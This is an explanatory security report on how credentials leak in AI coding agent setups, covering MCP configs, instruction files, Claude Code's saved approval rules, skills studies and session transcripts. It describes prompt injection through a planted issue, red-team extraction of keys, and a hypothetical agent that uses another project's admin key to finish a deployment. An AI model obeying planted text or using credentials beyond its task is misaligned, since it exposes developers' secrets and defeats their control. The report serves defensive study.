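# Credential exposure and over-privileged tool combinations in AI coding agent setups

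## What a coding agent can reach on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a language model that does software work through a program that lets it read and change files, run commands and call outside services. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, edits the source files and runs the tests again.

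Developers often run coding agents on their own laptops, under their own user accounts. Those laptops hold credentials, such as API keys, passwords, access tokens and private keys, which grant access to anyone who has them. Some credentials sit in the agent's configuration files and can leak from there. The agent's tools, which are actions it can call, such as reading a file or posting a comment, create a different risk. Several tools that are harmless alone can together let an outsider read private data and send it away. Assessing either risk starts with listing what the agent can reach, which is usually more than the developer expects.

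### How the agent works

The model only produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the agentic harness, supplies everything else, including file access, the shell, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's own instructions, the current folder and the request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the developer, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running `cat README.md`. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

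A model's context is all the text it receives in a session. Codex sends the conversation so far with every new request. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. So if a command prints a password, the password enters the context, and every later request sends it to the server that runs the model.

A coding agent checks permissions before it executes a command the model has requested. Anthropic explains that developers can write rules in Claude Code that deny a tool call, require confirmation for it, or allow it without confirmation. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. The program enforces these rules regardless of what the model tries to do. An instruction file that says "never push to the main branch" influences what the model attempts, but cannot block a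 push.

How often Claude Code asks for confirmation depends on its mode. In manual mode, it asks before it edits a file or runs most shell commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so developers may not read each command before it runs.

### The parts of a setup, and which of them travel

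The agent's behaviour depends on files in several places. Some belong to the developer and stay on the laptop, while others belong to the project, so everyone who clones the repository gets a copy.

Settings files hold preferences and permissions. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` are plain text that the agent reads at the start of each session. A skill is a folder of written instructions and scripts, often downloaded from a stranger, that the agent loads for a particular kind of job. An MCP server is a program that offers extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. It may run on the laptop as a subprocess of the agent, or at a web address. Many servers need their own credential. Anthropic's *MCP quickstart* describes how a developer can supply it as a token in a request header or as an environment variable (a named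 value that a program receives when it starts) set in the `env` field of the server's configuration entry.

Claude Code's layout looks like this:

| Part | Where it lives | Does it travel with the repository? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User settings | `~/.claude/settings.json` in the home directory | No |
| Project settings | `.claude/settings.json` in the project | Yes, once someone commits the file |
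| Local settings | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project | Normally not; Claude Code tells git to ignore the file when it first writes it |
| MCP servers for one developer | `~/.claude.json` | No |
| MCP servers for the team | `.mcp.json` in the project | Yes, once someone commits the file |
| Instruction files | `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` in the project | Yes |
| Skills | The project's `.claude` folder, or `~/.claude` | Only those in the project folder |
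| Environment variables | The developer's shell, or an `env` entry in a settings or MCP file | Only those in a file that travels |

Claude Code stores approval rules in its settings files, alongside other settings. When a developer answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule, normally in the local settings file, and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that repository. A team can also commit allow rules in the project settings. Anthropic notes that the program merges these lists across files, so permissions from several places add up. An organisation can also use managed settings, which take precedence over all of these files.

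A page on the documentation host Mintlify lists similar project-level configuration files for other agents (Cursor, VS Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), all meant to be committed with the code.

Anything a developer writes in a committed file, including a key, leaves the laptop with that file, and cloning a repository brings in whatever strangers have written in its files. To limit the second risk, Claude Code's trust check ignores a repository's allow rules and most of its environment values until the developer confirms that they trust the folder. Rules that deny or ask take effect immediately. New MCP servers from a repository also need approval. Anthropic says the trust check is off when someone runs the program non-interactively with the `-p` flag, as scripts do.

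### Why holding a key is enough

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts credentials into nine types, including API keys, database connection strings, private keys for remote login, session cookies, the shared secrets that verify automated notifications, and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases.

Many of these credentials work for anyone who has a copy. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common kind of access token, calls it a bearer token for this reason. An ordinary API key works the same way, because the service checks that the key is valid but not who sent it. A thief who copies the key can therefore use it from another continent, while the owner's copy keeps working and nothing looks wrong. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys*, keys are also easy to expose because they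 are sent with requests and may end up in logs. An owner can limit the damage by restricting what a key can do, but only if they do so before the theft.

### Ambient authority

A coding agent rarely needs separate permission to open a file on a developer's machine. When a program asks to open a file, it supplies only the file's name. The operating system checks which user the program is running as and lets the program read the file if that user may read it. Computer scientists call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because it runs as a particular user, without a separate grant for each resource.

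A coding agent passes its access on to the programs it runs. When a developer starts the agent from a terminal, it runs under the developer's account and, by default, inherits the environment variables set in that terminal. When the agent runs `npm test`, the test runner and every package the tests load run under the same account with much the same environment. Any of them can open the file where Amazon's command-line tools store cloud keys. Chen and colleagues report that skills, which in many agents run directly on the user's machine, get implicit access to environment variables, configuration files containing keys, and the network. The same is true of a locally run MCP server.

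Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The permission check narrows this access somewhat, but it evaluates the text of a command. The operating system sets access by user account, so when a developer approves `npm test`, the processes it starts can read everything the account can read.

Permission checks are also loosest for reading. Claude Code asks before using its file-reading tools outside the project folder in manual mode, but not in auto mode. In either mode, shell commands on a built-in read-only list, such as `cat` and `grep`, normally run without a prompt, even on paths outside the project unless the developer changes a setting. Anthropic also warns that a rule against a particular shell command is not a security boundary around the program it names, because the same program can be started in another form that the rule does not match. For limits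 that apply however a command is written, it points developers to a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network addresses a process can reach.

On a Mac, Claude Code stores its own login credentials in the system's Keychain when it can. On Linux and Windows, it protects them with file permissions, which keep out the machine's other users but don't stop a process already running as the developer from reading them.

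### Prompt injection

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the bug reported in issue 41 of a public project. Anyone with an account on the hosting site can write such an issue. This one describes a real bug, but further down, the person who wrote it asks AI agents to look up some private settings and post them in a reply. The program fetches the issue and appends its text to the context, as it would a README. The developer's request and the stranger's are now in the same prompt, and the model may act on both.

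In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to exploit a conventional bug in the agent or break into any system.

Developers of these systems try to mark the difference between instructions and data. Codex labels each message in its prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with the system's instructions above the user's. Other developers train models to prefer instructions over anything that arrives as data, or run detectors on incoming text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, treats all such measures as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that does not inherently make one. They can make attacks succeed less often, but defenders should still plan for attacks that get through.

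The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

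Hardy's compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong on the day someone gave it the extra permission. A coding agent is in a similar position. Reading strangers' bug reports is part of its ordinary work, and how much damage instructions planted in a report can do depends on what else the agent can reach. The agent's problem is harder to fix, because a redesign could make the compiler state which of its two sources of authority it was using for each file, while a language model has no equally firm way to keep its owner's words apart from a stranger's.

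### Four ways to harm

Credentials often leak by accident, with no attacker involved, although prompt injection gets most of the attention. A developer pastes a key into `.mcp.json` and commits the file, or leaves a line in a skill's code that prints a token for debugging. Of the 520 leaking skills that Chen and colleagues confirmed, they attributed 437 to negligence and judged 83 malicious.

A prompt injection attacker has no code on the laptop and no account at the company. They supply only text and rely on the agent to carry out the attack with its legitimate tools.

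An attack through a malicious package or repository depends less on chance than prompt injection does. The developer installs or clones the attacker's code or configuration, and once it runs, ambient authority gives it the developer's access whether or not the attacker can manipulate the model. The two kinds of attack overlap, since a skill consists partly of prose. A few of the cases in Chen and colleagues' sample had no executable code and worked purely through instructions to the model.

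An agent can also overreach without any attacker involved, by using access that its task does not call for. For example, an agent has to deploy a test version of a website, but the deployment fails for lack of permission. The agent searches the disk, finds an administrator's key that belongs to another project, and uses it to finish the task. The developer's only mistake was leaving the key where the agent could find it.

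Keeping these risks apart helps because a defence against one may do nothing for another. A program that searches repositories for committed keys will catch the key pasted into `.mcp.json` but won't stop an attack through a planted bug report, and vetting packages does not stop an overeager agent.

### An example setup

Take a developer at a software company who runs a coding agent on a laptop, under an ordinary user account. The company has both public and private repositories. The agent has seven tools:

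| Tool | What it does | What it can reach |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `read_file` | Reads a file | The whole home directory, key files included |
| `write_file` | Creates or changes a file | Files on the laptop |
| `shell` | Runs a command | Whatever the developer could do from the command line |
| `web_fetch` | Fetches a web page | Addresses on the internet |
| `issue_read` | Reads an issue and its comments | All the company's repositories, public and private |
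| `issue_comment` | Posts a comment on an issue | The same repositories, through the same token |
| `db_query` | Sends a query to the company's database | Everything an administrator can see or change there |

The two issue tools share one token, which is valid for all of the company's repositories. The database tool comes from an MCP server. The MCP configuration contains the database's connection string, which includes its address and an administrator's user name and password.

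## Where configuration files hold keys

The example setup already has one exposed credential, the administrator's password in the MCP configuration. Keys can also end up in an agent's other files, either because developers paste them in or because the agent writes them there during ordinary work. These are the places to check in a Claude Code setup. Other agents have similar files under different names.

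| Location | How a key gets in | How outsiders can get it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `.mcp.json` in the project | A developer pastes it in when adding a server | The team commits the file to share the server |
| `~/.claude.json` and its backups | A developer pastes it in for a server that only they use | Malicious code running as the developer reads the home directory |
| `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and other instruction files | A developer types it as a note to the agent, or the agent saves it as a memory | The team commits the file with the code |
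| `.claude/settings.local.json` | Claude Code saves an approved command that contains it | Someone commits the file by accident, or publishes it inside a package |
| `.claude/settings.json` | An allow rule or an `env` entry contains it | The team commits the file to share its settings |
| Saved transcripts and memory files | A program records a session in which the key appeared | Someone commits the record with the rest of the project |

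### MCP configuration

Most MCP servers take their credential from a command-line argument or an environment variable, and the agent's program often fills these in from a configuration file, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). The security firm saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. A configuration with two such servers might look like this:

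```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "maps": {
      "command": "maps-server",
      "env": { "MAPS_API_KEY": "<the key itself>" }
    },
    "database": {
      "command": "db-server",
      "args": ["postgresql://admin:<password>@db.example.com/main"]
    }
  }
}
```

The maps key is easy to spot because its field has an obvious name. The database password is inside a connection string in a list of arguments, so a search for "key", "token" or "password" will not find it.

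The main alternative is OAuth. The developer logs in to the service, and the server receives a short-lived token that covers only part of the account. Trail of Bits recommends OAuth where it is available, but many services that people want to connect don't support it.

Few MCP servers use OAuth. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes a survey by the security company Astrix of more than 5,200 open-source servers (5,205, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP server security and the governance gap teams are missing*). The survey found that 88% need credentials. It also found that 53% rely on static ones, such as API keys and personal access tokens, which keep working until someone cancels them, while 8.5% use OAuth. Astrix Security's *Astrix researchers uncover credential risk in the majority of MCP servers* adds that 79% of API keys in the survey reach the server through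 environment variables.

These percentages describe how programmers wrote the servers, not how developers store the keys, and they count a server that nobody installs as much as a popular one. An environment variable need not leak a key, since a developer can fill it from a password manager when the agent starts. The risk arises when a developer writes the key itself into a file.

A 2026 report on leaked credentials by GitGuardian, a company that makes secret-scanning software, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. GitGuardian partly blames documentation, because popular setup guides often tell developers to put the key directly in the configuration file, a command-line argument or a connection string.

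Some of the other 91% surely no longer work, but others may, because a scanner can confirm a key only when it has an automatic way to test it, and it has none for many kinds of credential. The 2,117 confirmed keys are therefore a minimum. GitGuardian warns that a team that ranks leaks by confirmed validity alone would miss 46% of the critical ones.

A key in `.mcp.json` easily becomes public because the file is meant to be shared. In a private repository, only people with access can see the key, but that includes anyone who gets access later. GitGuardian finds internal repositories about six times as likely as public ones to contain hard-coded secrets, probably because people are less careful when they think no outsider will see the code.

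Servers that a developer adds for personal use go into `~/.claude.json`, which is outside the project, so Git does not normally pick it up. Claude Code copies the file before writing to it and, according to Anthropic, keeps the five most recent copies in `~/.claude/backups/`. If Claude Code cannot parse the file, it also saves a copy of the broken version there. A developer who deletes a key from `~/.claude.json` may therefore still have it in several backups.

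Malicious code can read keys in files that never leave the laptop. In Shai-Hulud 2, a November 2025 attack that spread through software packages, the attackers stole credentials from machines that installed the packages. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places, an average of nearly nine places per secret. Most of the machines (59%) were build servers, so the figures don't represent a typical laptop. Still, a key found in one file is probably in others too.

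### Instruction files

People put keys in instruction files because the files feel like private notes to an assistant, even though no server needs a key there to start. One kind of note appeared repeatedly in the files examined for *The New .env*, an August 2026 study by the security company Radware. The note explains how to fix an "API key invalid" error by showing a placeholder marked as wrong and, below it, the author's own working key marked as right. The key is exposed when the author publishes the file with the project.

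Radware used GitHub's code search to list about 100,000 instruction files of nine types in about 45,000 public repositories. It searched them with deliberately loose patterns, accepting many false alarms to catch as many real keys as possible, and found at least one possible key in 24,441 files. It then used a language model, Claude Haiku, to check each match in context and sort the files into three groups. "Confirmed" meant a usable credential for an outside service. "Weak" meant something real but of little value, such as a password for a test database on the developer's own machine. Everything else counted as a false positive, including placeholders and references to environment variables.

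The researchers checked 210 of the model's verdicts by hand. About 88% of the sampled "confirmed" verdicts were right, and none of the 120 sampled findings that the model had labeled false positives was a real secret. The researchers then reviewed every confirmed and weak finding by hand and removed the remaining errors. This left about 100 confirmed credentials and 300 weak ones, in 381 repositories with 354 different owners. A single copied template cannot explain leaks spread this evenly across repositories and owners.

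The six file types with the most findings were:

| File type | Files scanned | Confirmed | Confirmed, as a share | Confirmed or weak | Confirmed or weak, as a share |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| `GEMINI.md` | 29,609 | 62 | 0.21% | 142 | 0.48% |
| `AGENT.md` | 14,289 | 24 | 0.17% | 99 | 0.69% |
| Copilot instructions | 15,000 | 8 | 0.05% | 79 | 0.53% |
| Copilot prompts | 15,000 | 6 | 0.04% | 23 | 0.15% |
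| Windsurf rules | 9,788 | 5 | 0.05% | 11 | 0.11% |
| `QWEN.md` | 5,000 | 3 | 0.06% | 33 | 0.66% |

Radware's summary gives a rate of about 0.7% for one common file type, `AGENT.md`, but weak credentials account for three quarters of that. The rate for keys that would be of much use to an outsider is closer to one file in 500, even in the worst file type. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the search index is incomplete and the pattern search has gaps. The nine file types did not include `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, so the study gives no rate for the files that Claude Code and Codex users are most likely to have.

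Google API keys were the most common find, as expected given the many `GEMINI.md` files in the sample. The researchers also found OpenAI keys, payment and email service keys, and connection strings for production databases that included passwords. They tested keys where the provider offered a free and harmless way to do so, such as a request to list the available models. Of the keys they could test conclusively, 60% still worked.

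Radware's figure is much higher than GitGuardian's 8.8%, but I don't think this means that keys in instruction files stay valid longer. GitGuardian divided its valid keys by everything it had found, including keys with no automatic test, while Radware divided by only the keys it could test, after people had removed false alarms by hand. The two percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, and neither gives the odds that a particular leaked key still works.

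The researchers also traced each key to the commit that introduced it and looked for signs of an AI author, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. Only 10% to 16% of the commits had such signs, depending on how strict the test was, and Radware concludes that people typed most of the keys by hand. This seems likely, but the test can miss keys added by agents, because developers can turn these markers off or commit an agent's edits themselves. Some agents do save keys without anyone typing them into the file. For instance, Gemini's command-line agent keeps a list of memories in `GEMINI.md`, and the researchers found keys in such lists.

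GitGuardian reports that commits made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for public GitHub commits in general. People who use a coding agent may also connect their projects to more outside services, which could explain some of the gap, and GitGuardian itself does not treat the gap as a simple failure of the tool. Comparing the same developers with and without the agent would be more informative.

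Checking a project's other documentation is a poor substitute for opening the instruction files, because in two thirds of the leaking repositories the key was in none of the other text files, such as the README or the setup guide. The comparison did not cover source code or `.env` files, so some of the keys may have been there as well. A key in an instruction file leaves the laptop even if it is never made public, since it is sent to the model's provider with the rest of the context.

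### Approval rules

Claude Code writes `.claude/settings.local.json` itself, so the file can contain a key even if the developer never typed one into a configuration file.

Suppose the developer in the example setup asks how many orders came in yesterday. The agent proposes a shell command that starts with `PGPASSWORD=` and the database password, then calls the Postgres client. The developer reads it, sees nothing wrong, and picks "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow rule. Sometimes the rule is a pattern that covers a family of commands, such as `Bash(npm run test *)`, but often it is the full command, word for word, as TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains. In that case, the password is saved in plain text in the project folder.

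A web request with an access token in its header has the same effect. An exact rule covers only one command, so a slightly different query can bring another prompt and leave another copy of the password. Secrets therefore build up in these files over time. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro examined public copies of the files in November 2026 and found a real secret in about one in ten of those above 8 kilobytes, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those below 500 bytes.

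Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The choice of model makes no difference, because the program around the model saves the rule. Apiiro also compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes the complete approved command to a project file by default, as reported in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

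The file may be in a different folder than a developer expects. Current versions of Claude Code normally keep it at the root of the repository, even when a session starts in a subfolder. Versions before 2.1.211 kept it in the folder where the session started, and Anthropic notes that newer versions still read files left there. On Windows and outside git repositories, current versions still keep it in the starting folder. An inventory should therefore cover every `.claude` folder in the project.

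### Why the ignore entry fails

Claude Code tries to keep `settings.local.json` out of commits. The first time it writes the file in a repository that doesn't already ignore it, it adds the file to the user's personal Git ignore list, which applies to all of that user's repositories on the machine. It does not change the repository's own `.gitignore`, which is shared with the code. This protection has three gaps.

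Someone who clones the project on another machine gets its `.gitignore` but not the developer's personal ignore list. Claude Code adds an entry for `settings.local.json` on the new machine once it writes that file there. Until then, nothing stops git from picking up a copy that arrived some other way, for example if the developer copied the whole folder across or made the file by hand. Anthropic tells people who create the file themselves to add it to `.gitignore`.

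Many projects start as a plain folder. Claude Code saves approvals to a settings file even there, but it adds the ignore entry for that file only when it writes inside a git repository. If the developer later turns the folder into a repository and commits everything in it, the settings file is committed too. This puts a developer's first project at risk. A developer who has already used Claude Code in another repository on the same machine should be safe, because the ignore entry covers every repository on that machine.

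Ignore rules don't apply to files that git already tracks. Once someone commits the settings file, git tracks every later change to it, even if an ignore list names it. Claude Code keeps adding approved commands to that file, and Cornelißen points out that it does so without warning.

The agent itself often makes the commits. Apiiro traced the file's history in 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, at least one commit that changed it listed Claude as co-author. Cornelißen reports that Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model against including `.env` and `credentials.json` but don't mention Claude Code's own settings file.

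### What Apiiro found on GitHub

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of `settings.local.json`. Of these, 1,122 contained real secrets, 1,379 in total. Apiiro counted a value as real if it matched the format of a known provider's keys (636 cases) or was a password or token next to the address of a publicly reachable server (743 cases). It did not count passwords for databases on the developer's own laptop.

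Database passwords were the largest group, with 379. There were also 225 keys and account tokens for the database service Supabase, 43 remote logins to public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm, 23 Amazon cloud keys and 6 private keys. Some of these credentials gave very broad access. IT Post mentions the database owner's password for a medical records application and a cloud key with administrator rights at a company that sells databases.

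The current copies were only part of the leak:

| Where Apiiro looked | Secrets or files found |
| :- | :- |
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of the same file in git history | 734 further secrets, in 509 repositories |
| Shared `settings.json` (76,011 copies) | 298 files with secrets |
| All of these together with agent transcripts and similar files | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

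The 734 secrets in old versions are probably there because someone noticed the problem and deleted the line or the file. The secrets remained exposed because anyone who can see a repository can also see its earlier versions. People had also made 211 forks (copies under their own accounts) of 74 of the repositories, and these still contained the same secrets.

The median leak was 217 days old, counting from the first commit, and in 118 repositories the leak was more than a year old. All the files were still public when Apiiro looked, so the full exposure will have been longer.

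Some press coverage misreported the number of secrets in the local settings files. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122, plus 1,160 found elsewhere, which adds up to only 2,282. The correct figure for the settings files is 1,379, which brings the sum to Apiiro's total of 2,539. TechSpot makes a similar mistake when it writes that two popular scanners missed 215 of roughly 1,100 secrets, since both numbers count files.

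Apiiro did not test any of the credentials or connect to any of the servers, so "real" means that a value looks like a working credential. Some of the 2,539 will have expired, though one organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key was valid. Apiiro, GitGuardian, Radware and Astrix all sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. I still think the basic finding is fairly trustworthy, because Anthropic's own documentation describes how approvals become saved rules, and because other people had run into the same leak before. A developer who writes as ironPeak committed the file by accident, found secrets among the saved commands, and released a tool that searches GitHub for other cases.

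### The same file in npm packages

Claude Code's settings file, and any keys in it, can leak through npm as well as git. npm is a public registry where JavaScript developers publish their code, and it builds each package from the contents of the project folder. The package can include the settings file without warning unless the developer has excluded the `.claude` folder or listed exactly which files to publish. The personal ignore list that Claude Code edits doesn't prevent this because it is a git setting.

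The security company Lakera measured how often npm packages expose credentials in `settings.local.json`, after a developer, Kirill Efimov, had spotted the file in published packages. Williams (2026) reported the results in April 2026 in *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages*. Lakera's program monitored the registry's feed, then downloaded each new or updated package and checked it for the file. Of roughly 46,500 packages, 428 contained it, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. Some were npm publishing tokens, which would let a thief release a malicious new version under the developer's name. Others were GitHub tokens, tokens that give full control of Telegram bots, and one complete npm login with user name, password and email address.

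A developer can delete a file from the next version of a package, but the old version stays on npm. Marking that version as deprecated only stops npm from choosing it by default.

About 8% of the settings files on npm contained credentials (33 of 428), against about 1% of those on GitHub (1,122 of 104,185). The difference is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the npm rate runs from roughly 5% to 11%, but it may partly reflect what the two companies counted. Lakera's npm count included email and password pairs for test accounts on the developer's own machine, which Apiiro's definition leaves out. With only 33 files, a few such logins would change the npm rate noticeably.

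The files probably differ too. Lakera saw newly published or updated packages, while Apiiro's search also found projects that people had tried once and abandoned. Active projects tend to have longer lists of approved commands, and in Apiiro's data, the risk rises steeply with file size. People who publish packages also handle publishing tokens more often than most. A fair comparison would have to apply the same definition to files of similar size from both places.

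Both studies covered only files that had already become public, and most never do, so neither percentage is the chance that a given developer's file contains a key. A developer can check one project's file in a minute by opening it and reading the list of allowed commands.

### Anthropic's reply

In a reply on the forum Hacker News on 7 November 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed that Claude Code had not removed secrets from the commands it saves. He wrote that the team was looking into ways to prevent the leak, including a basic secret scan inside Claude Code and having auto mode catch such cases. Cornelißen reports that the team wanted to build prototypes first.

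Cherny also argued that these files should almost never be in version control, and that the public cases arose when "the files were manually created and checked in", according to TechSpot. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 539 repositories in which Claude had co-authored a change to the file. A co-authored commit doesn't show who first added the file to git, and in many of these repositories it may well have been a person. But Claude Code normally creates the file itself, and once git tracks it, a routine request to commit all changes is enough to publish a new password.

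He advised users to turn on GitHub's secret scanning and to rely on auto mode instead of keeping lists of rules by hand. Auto mode should help somewhat, because a developer who sees fewer prompts has fewer chances to save a command. But another commenter pointed out that auto mode can still write sensitive commands to the settings files. Cherny called this a "good catch" and said the team was thinking about that too.

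A user had reported the problem to Anthropic in Claude Code's public bug tracker in August 2025. Users later reported that the program sometimes failed to add the ignore entry, and that it could save sensitive commands to a different file with no ignore entry. According to TechSpot, the tracker automatically closed all of these reports after 60 days without activity, and none led to a fix.

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had not named a fixed version or given a date for one. Developers can test a newer version by having the agent run a harmless command that contains a made-up password, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", and checking whether the password appears in `.claude/settings.local.json`.

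## How keys leak while the agent works

A key can leak during a session even if nobody wrote it in a settings or instruction file. Suppose the developer in the example setup keeps a payment service key in `.env`, as many projects do. The application reads this file when it starts, and git ignores it. A payment test then fails, and the developer asks the agent to find out why.

### From an ignored file to a commit

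The agent runs `cat .env` to check whether the key is missing. Claude Code normally allows this without a prompt and adds the output, key included, to the context.

The agent can also pick up a key without opening the file that holds it. A script may print its settings when it starts, and a failed database connection can produce an error message that includes the whole connection string. NVIDIA, whose testers attacked agents to find weak points, singles out command-line tools as a high risk because they store credentials in predictable places and readily print them. Keeping the key in an environment variable doesn't solve this. NVIDIA notes that security advice usually favours environment variables because they keep secrets off the disk, but an agent that runs commands can print its own environment.

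From there, the key goes to the model's provider with every later request. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, and organisations on its Enterprise plan can arrange zero retention. A copy at the provider is far less exposed than one on public GitHub, but the provider had no need for the payment key.

Claude Code also saves a transcript on the laptop so the developer can resume the session later. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, the value goes into the transcript, which is stored under `~/.claude/projects/`. The transcript is not encrypted, so any program running under the developer's account can read it. Claude Code keeps it for 30 days by default, and the developer can change this with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting.

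InfoQ reports that some of the keys Apiiro found on GitHub were in agent transcripts that people had stored in public repositories.

After reading a `.env` file, an agent can copy a live key into new code, according to Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security software. Endor Labs suggests this happens because models learned from public code containing many hardcoded keys and are geared toward producing code that runs. In the example, the agent might write a new payment test with the real key in it, see the test pass, and commit the file. The ignore entry for `.env` doesn't prevent this, because git ignores files by name and doesn't check their contents.

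In the same way, the key can end up in a log file, a pull request description or a comment on a public issue. If the agent puts the key in a shell command, an approval rule may save it too. NVIDIA's testers also extracted keys through conversation alone. Network restrictions stopped them from sending data out directly, but they gradually escalated their requests until agents revealed several secrets in the chat.

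Each of these steps adds a copy of the key and leaves the earlier copies in place. Keeping the key out of the context, which a later section covers, prevents all of these copies.

### Testing skills with fake keys

The most detailed evidence on how keys get into the context comes from the skills study by Chen and colleagues. They took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large open-source marketplace for skills, on 12 February 2026. It listed 170,226 skills, and they drew a random sample of one in ten. They then narrowed the sample in stages:

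| Stage | Skills remaining |
| :- | -: |
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Text or code contained a credential-related keyword | 8,679 |
| Closer analysis suggested unsafe handling | 3,156 |
| Suspicious behaviour in the sandbox | 1,427 |
| Leak confirmed by three reviewers | 520 |

For the closer analysis, a program searched for code that passed a credential to a function that sends data over the network, writes to a log or saves a file. It also searched the written instructions for credential words near verbs such as "send" or "store", and for phrases typical of prompt injection.

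The researchers then ran each of the 3,156 candidate skills with Claude Code in its own isolated container on a test machine. They supplied fake keys that looked like real Amazon or OpenAI keys through environment variables, configuration files and the skill's own login settings. Each key carried a marker unique to that skill, so they could trace it if it appeared in network traffic, an unexpected file or printed output.

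Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted instruction, such as a command on a web page to output the API key. The researchers flagged a skill if it leaked a key in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the runs with a planted instruction.

People had to make the final decision because a sandbox cannot tell a leak from normal use. A weather skill that sends a key to its weather service is doing its job. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its documentation said it would do, and cleared 907 of the 1,427. The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 separate issues between them. Of these, 1,371 were in the 437 negligent skills:

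| What the developer did | Issues | Skills affected |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Exposed a key in printed output, logs or a service's responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Wrote a key into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passed a key in a command-line argument or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Left a key in a temporary file, shell history or cache | 5 | 5 |

The first row accounts for 73.5% of the issues. Developers add print statements to check that a login works, then forget to remove them before publishing. In an ordinary program, the printed key appears only on the user's screen, but with an agent it also enters the context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens. The pattern affects 352 of the 437 negligent skills, so the high share of issues doesn't come from a few skills with dozens of print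 statements each.

### Reading the instructions with the code

In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the leak depended on the written instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function, and the function forwards it to an address that the instructions never mention. Read separately, the instructions look harmless and the code looks like an ordinary network request. The leak involved only code in another 107 skills and only the instructions in 16.

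Chen and colleagues conclude that neither a skill's code nor its instructions alone reveal these 397 leaks, which seems too strong. Their text analysis flagged only 309 of the 3,156 candidates, so code analysis alone must have sent at least 88 of the 397 to the sandbox. Code analysis can therefore find many suspicious skills, though a reviewer may need the instructions to decide whether the behaviour is legitimate. Searching for strings that look like keys is a weaker check, because a line that prints a key stored in a variable doesn't contain the key itself.

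### What "exploitable" means in the study

The study calls 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exploitable, meaning that each exposed credentials through at least one channel while it ran in the sandbox. Nobody used the fake keys to break into an account, and in most cases no outsider received them. The most common channel, found in 394 skills, was printed output, which puts a key in the context but doesn't deliver it to an attacker. In 68 skills, the code sent credentials to an attacker's address.

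Of the 520 skills, 237 leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs, and the researchers flagged them because they leaked when a planted instruction was present. Users of those skills would usually have to run into an attack before anything leaked, although the researchers describe the leaks from the 520 skills as happening during normal execution.

The other 54 skills had keys written into their files but did not leak them while running. The 89.6% figure excludes them, although anyone who downloads one can read the key without running anything.

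### Why fixing the original was not enough

The researchers reported all 520 skills to the marketplace, which removed the 83 malicious ones. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded keys. But deleting a key from the original doesn't delete it from forks, and Chen and colleagues found the removed keys in more than 50 independent forks. Malicious code spread in a similar way, with one attack program appearing in 330 files across 70 repositories under 15 different skill names.

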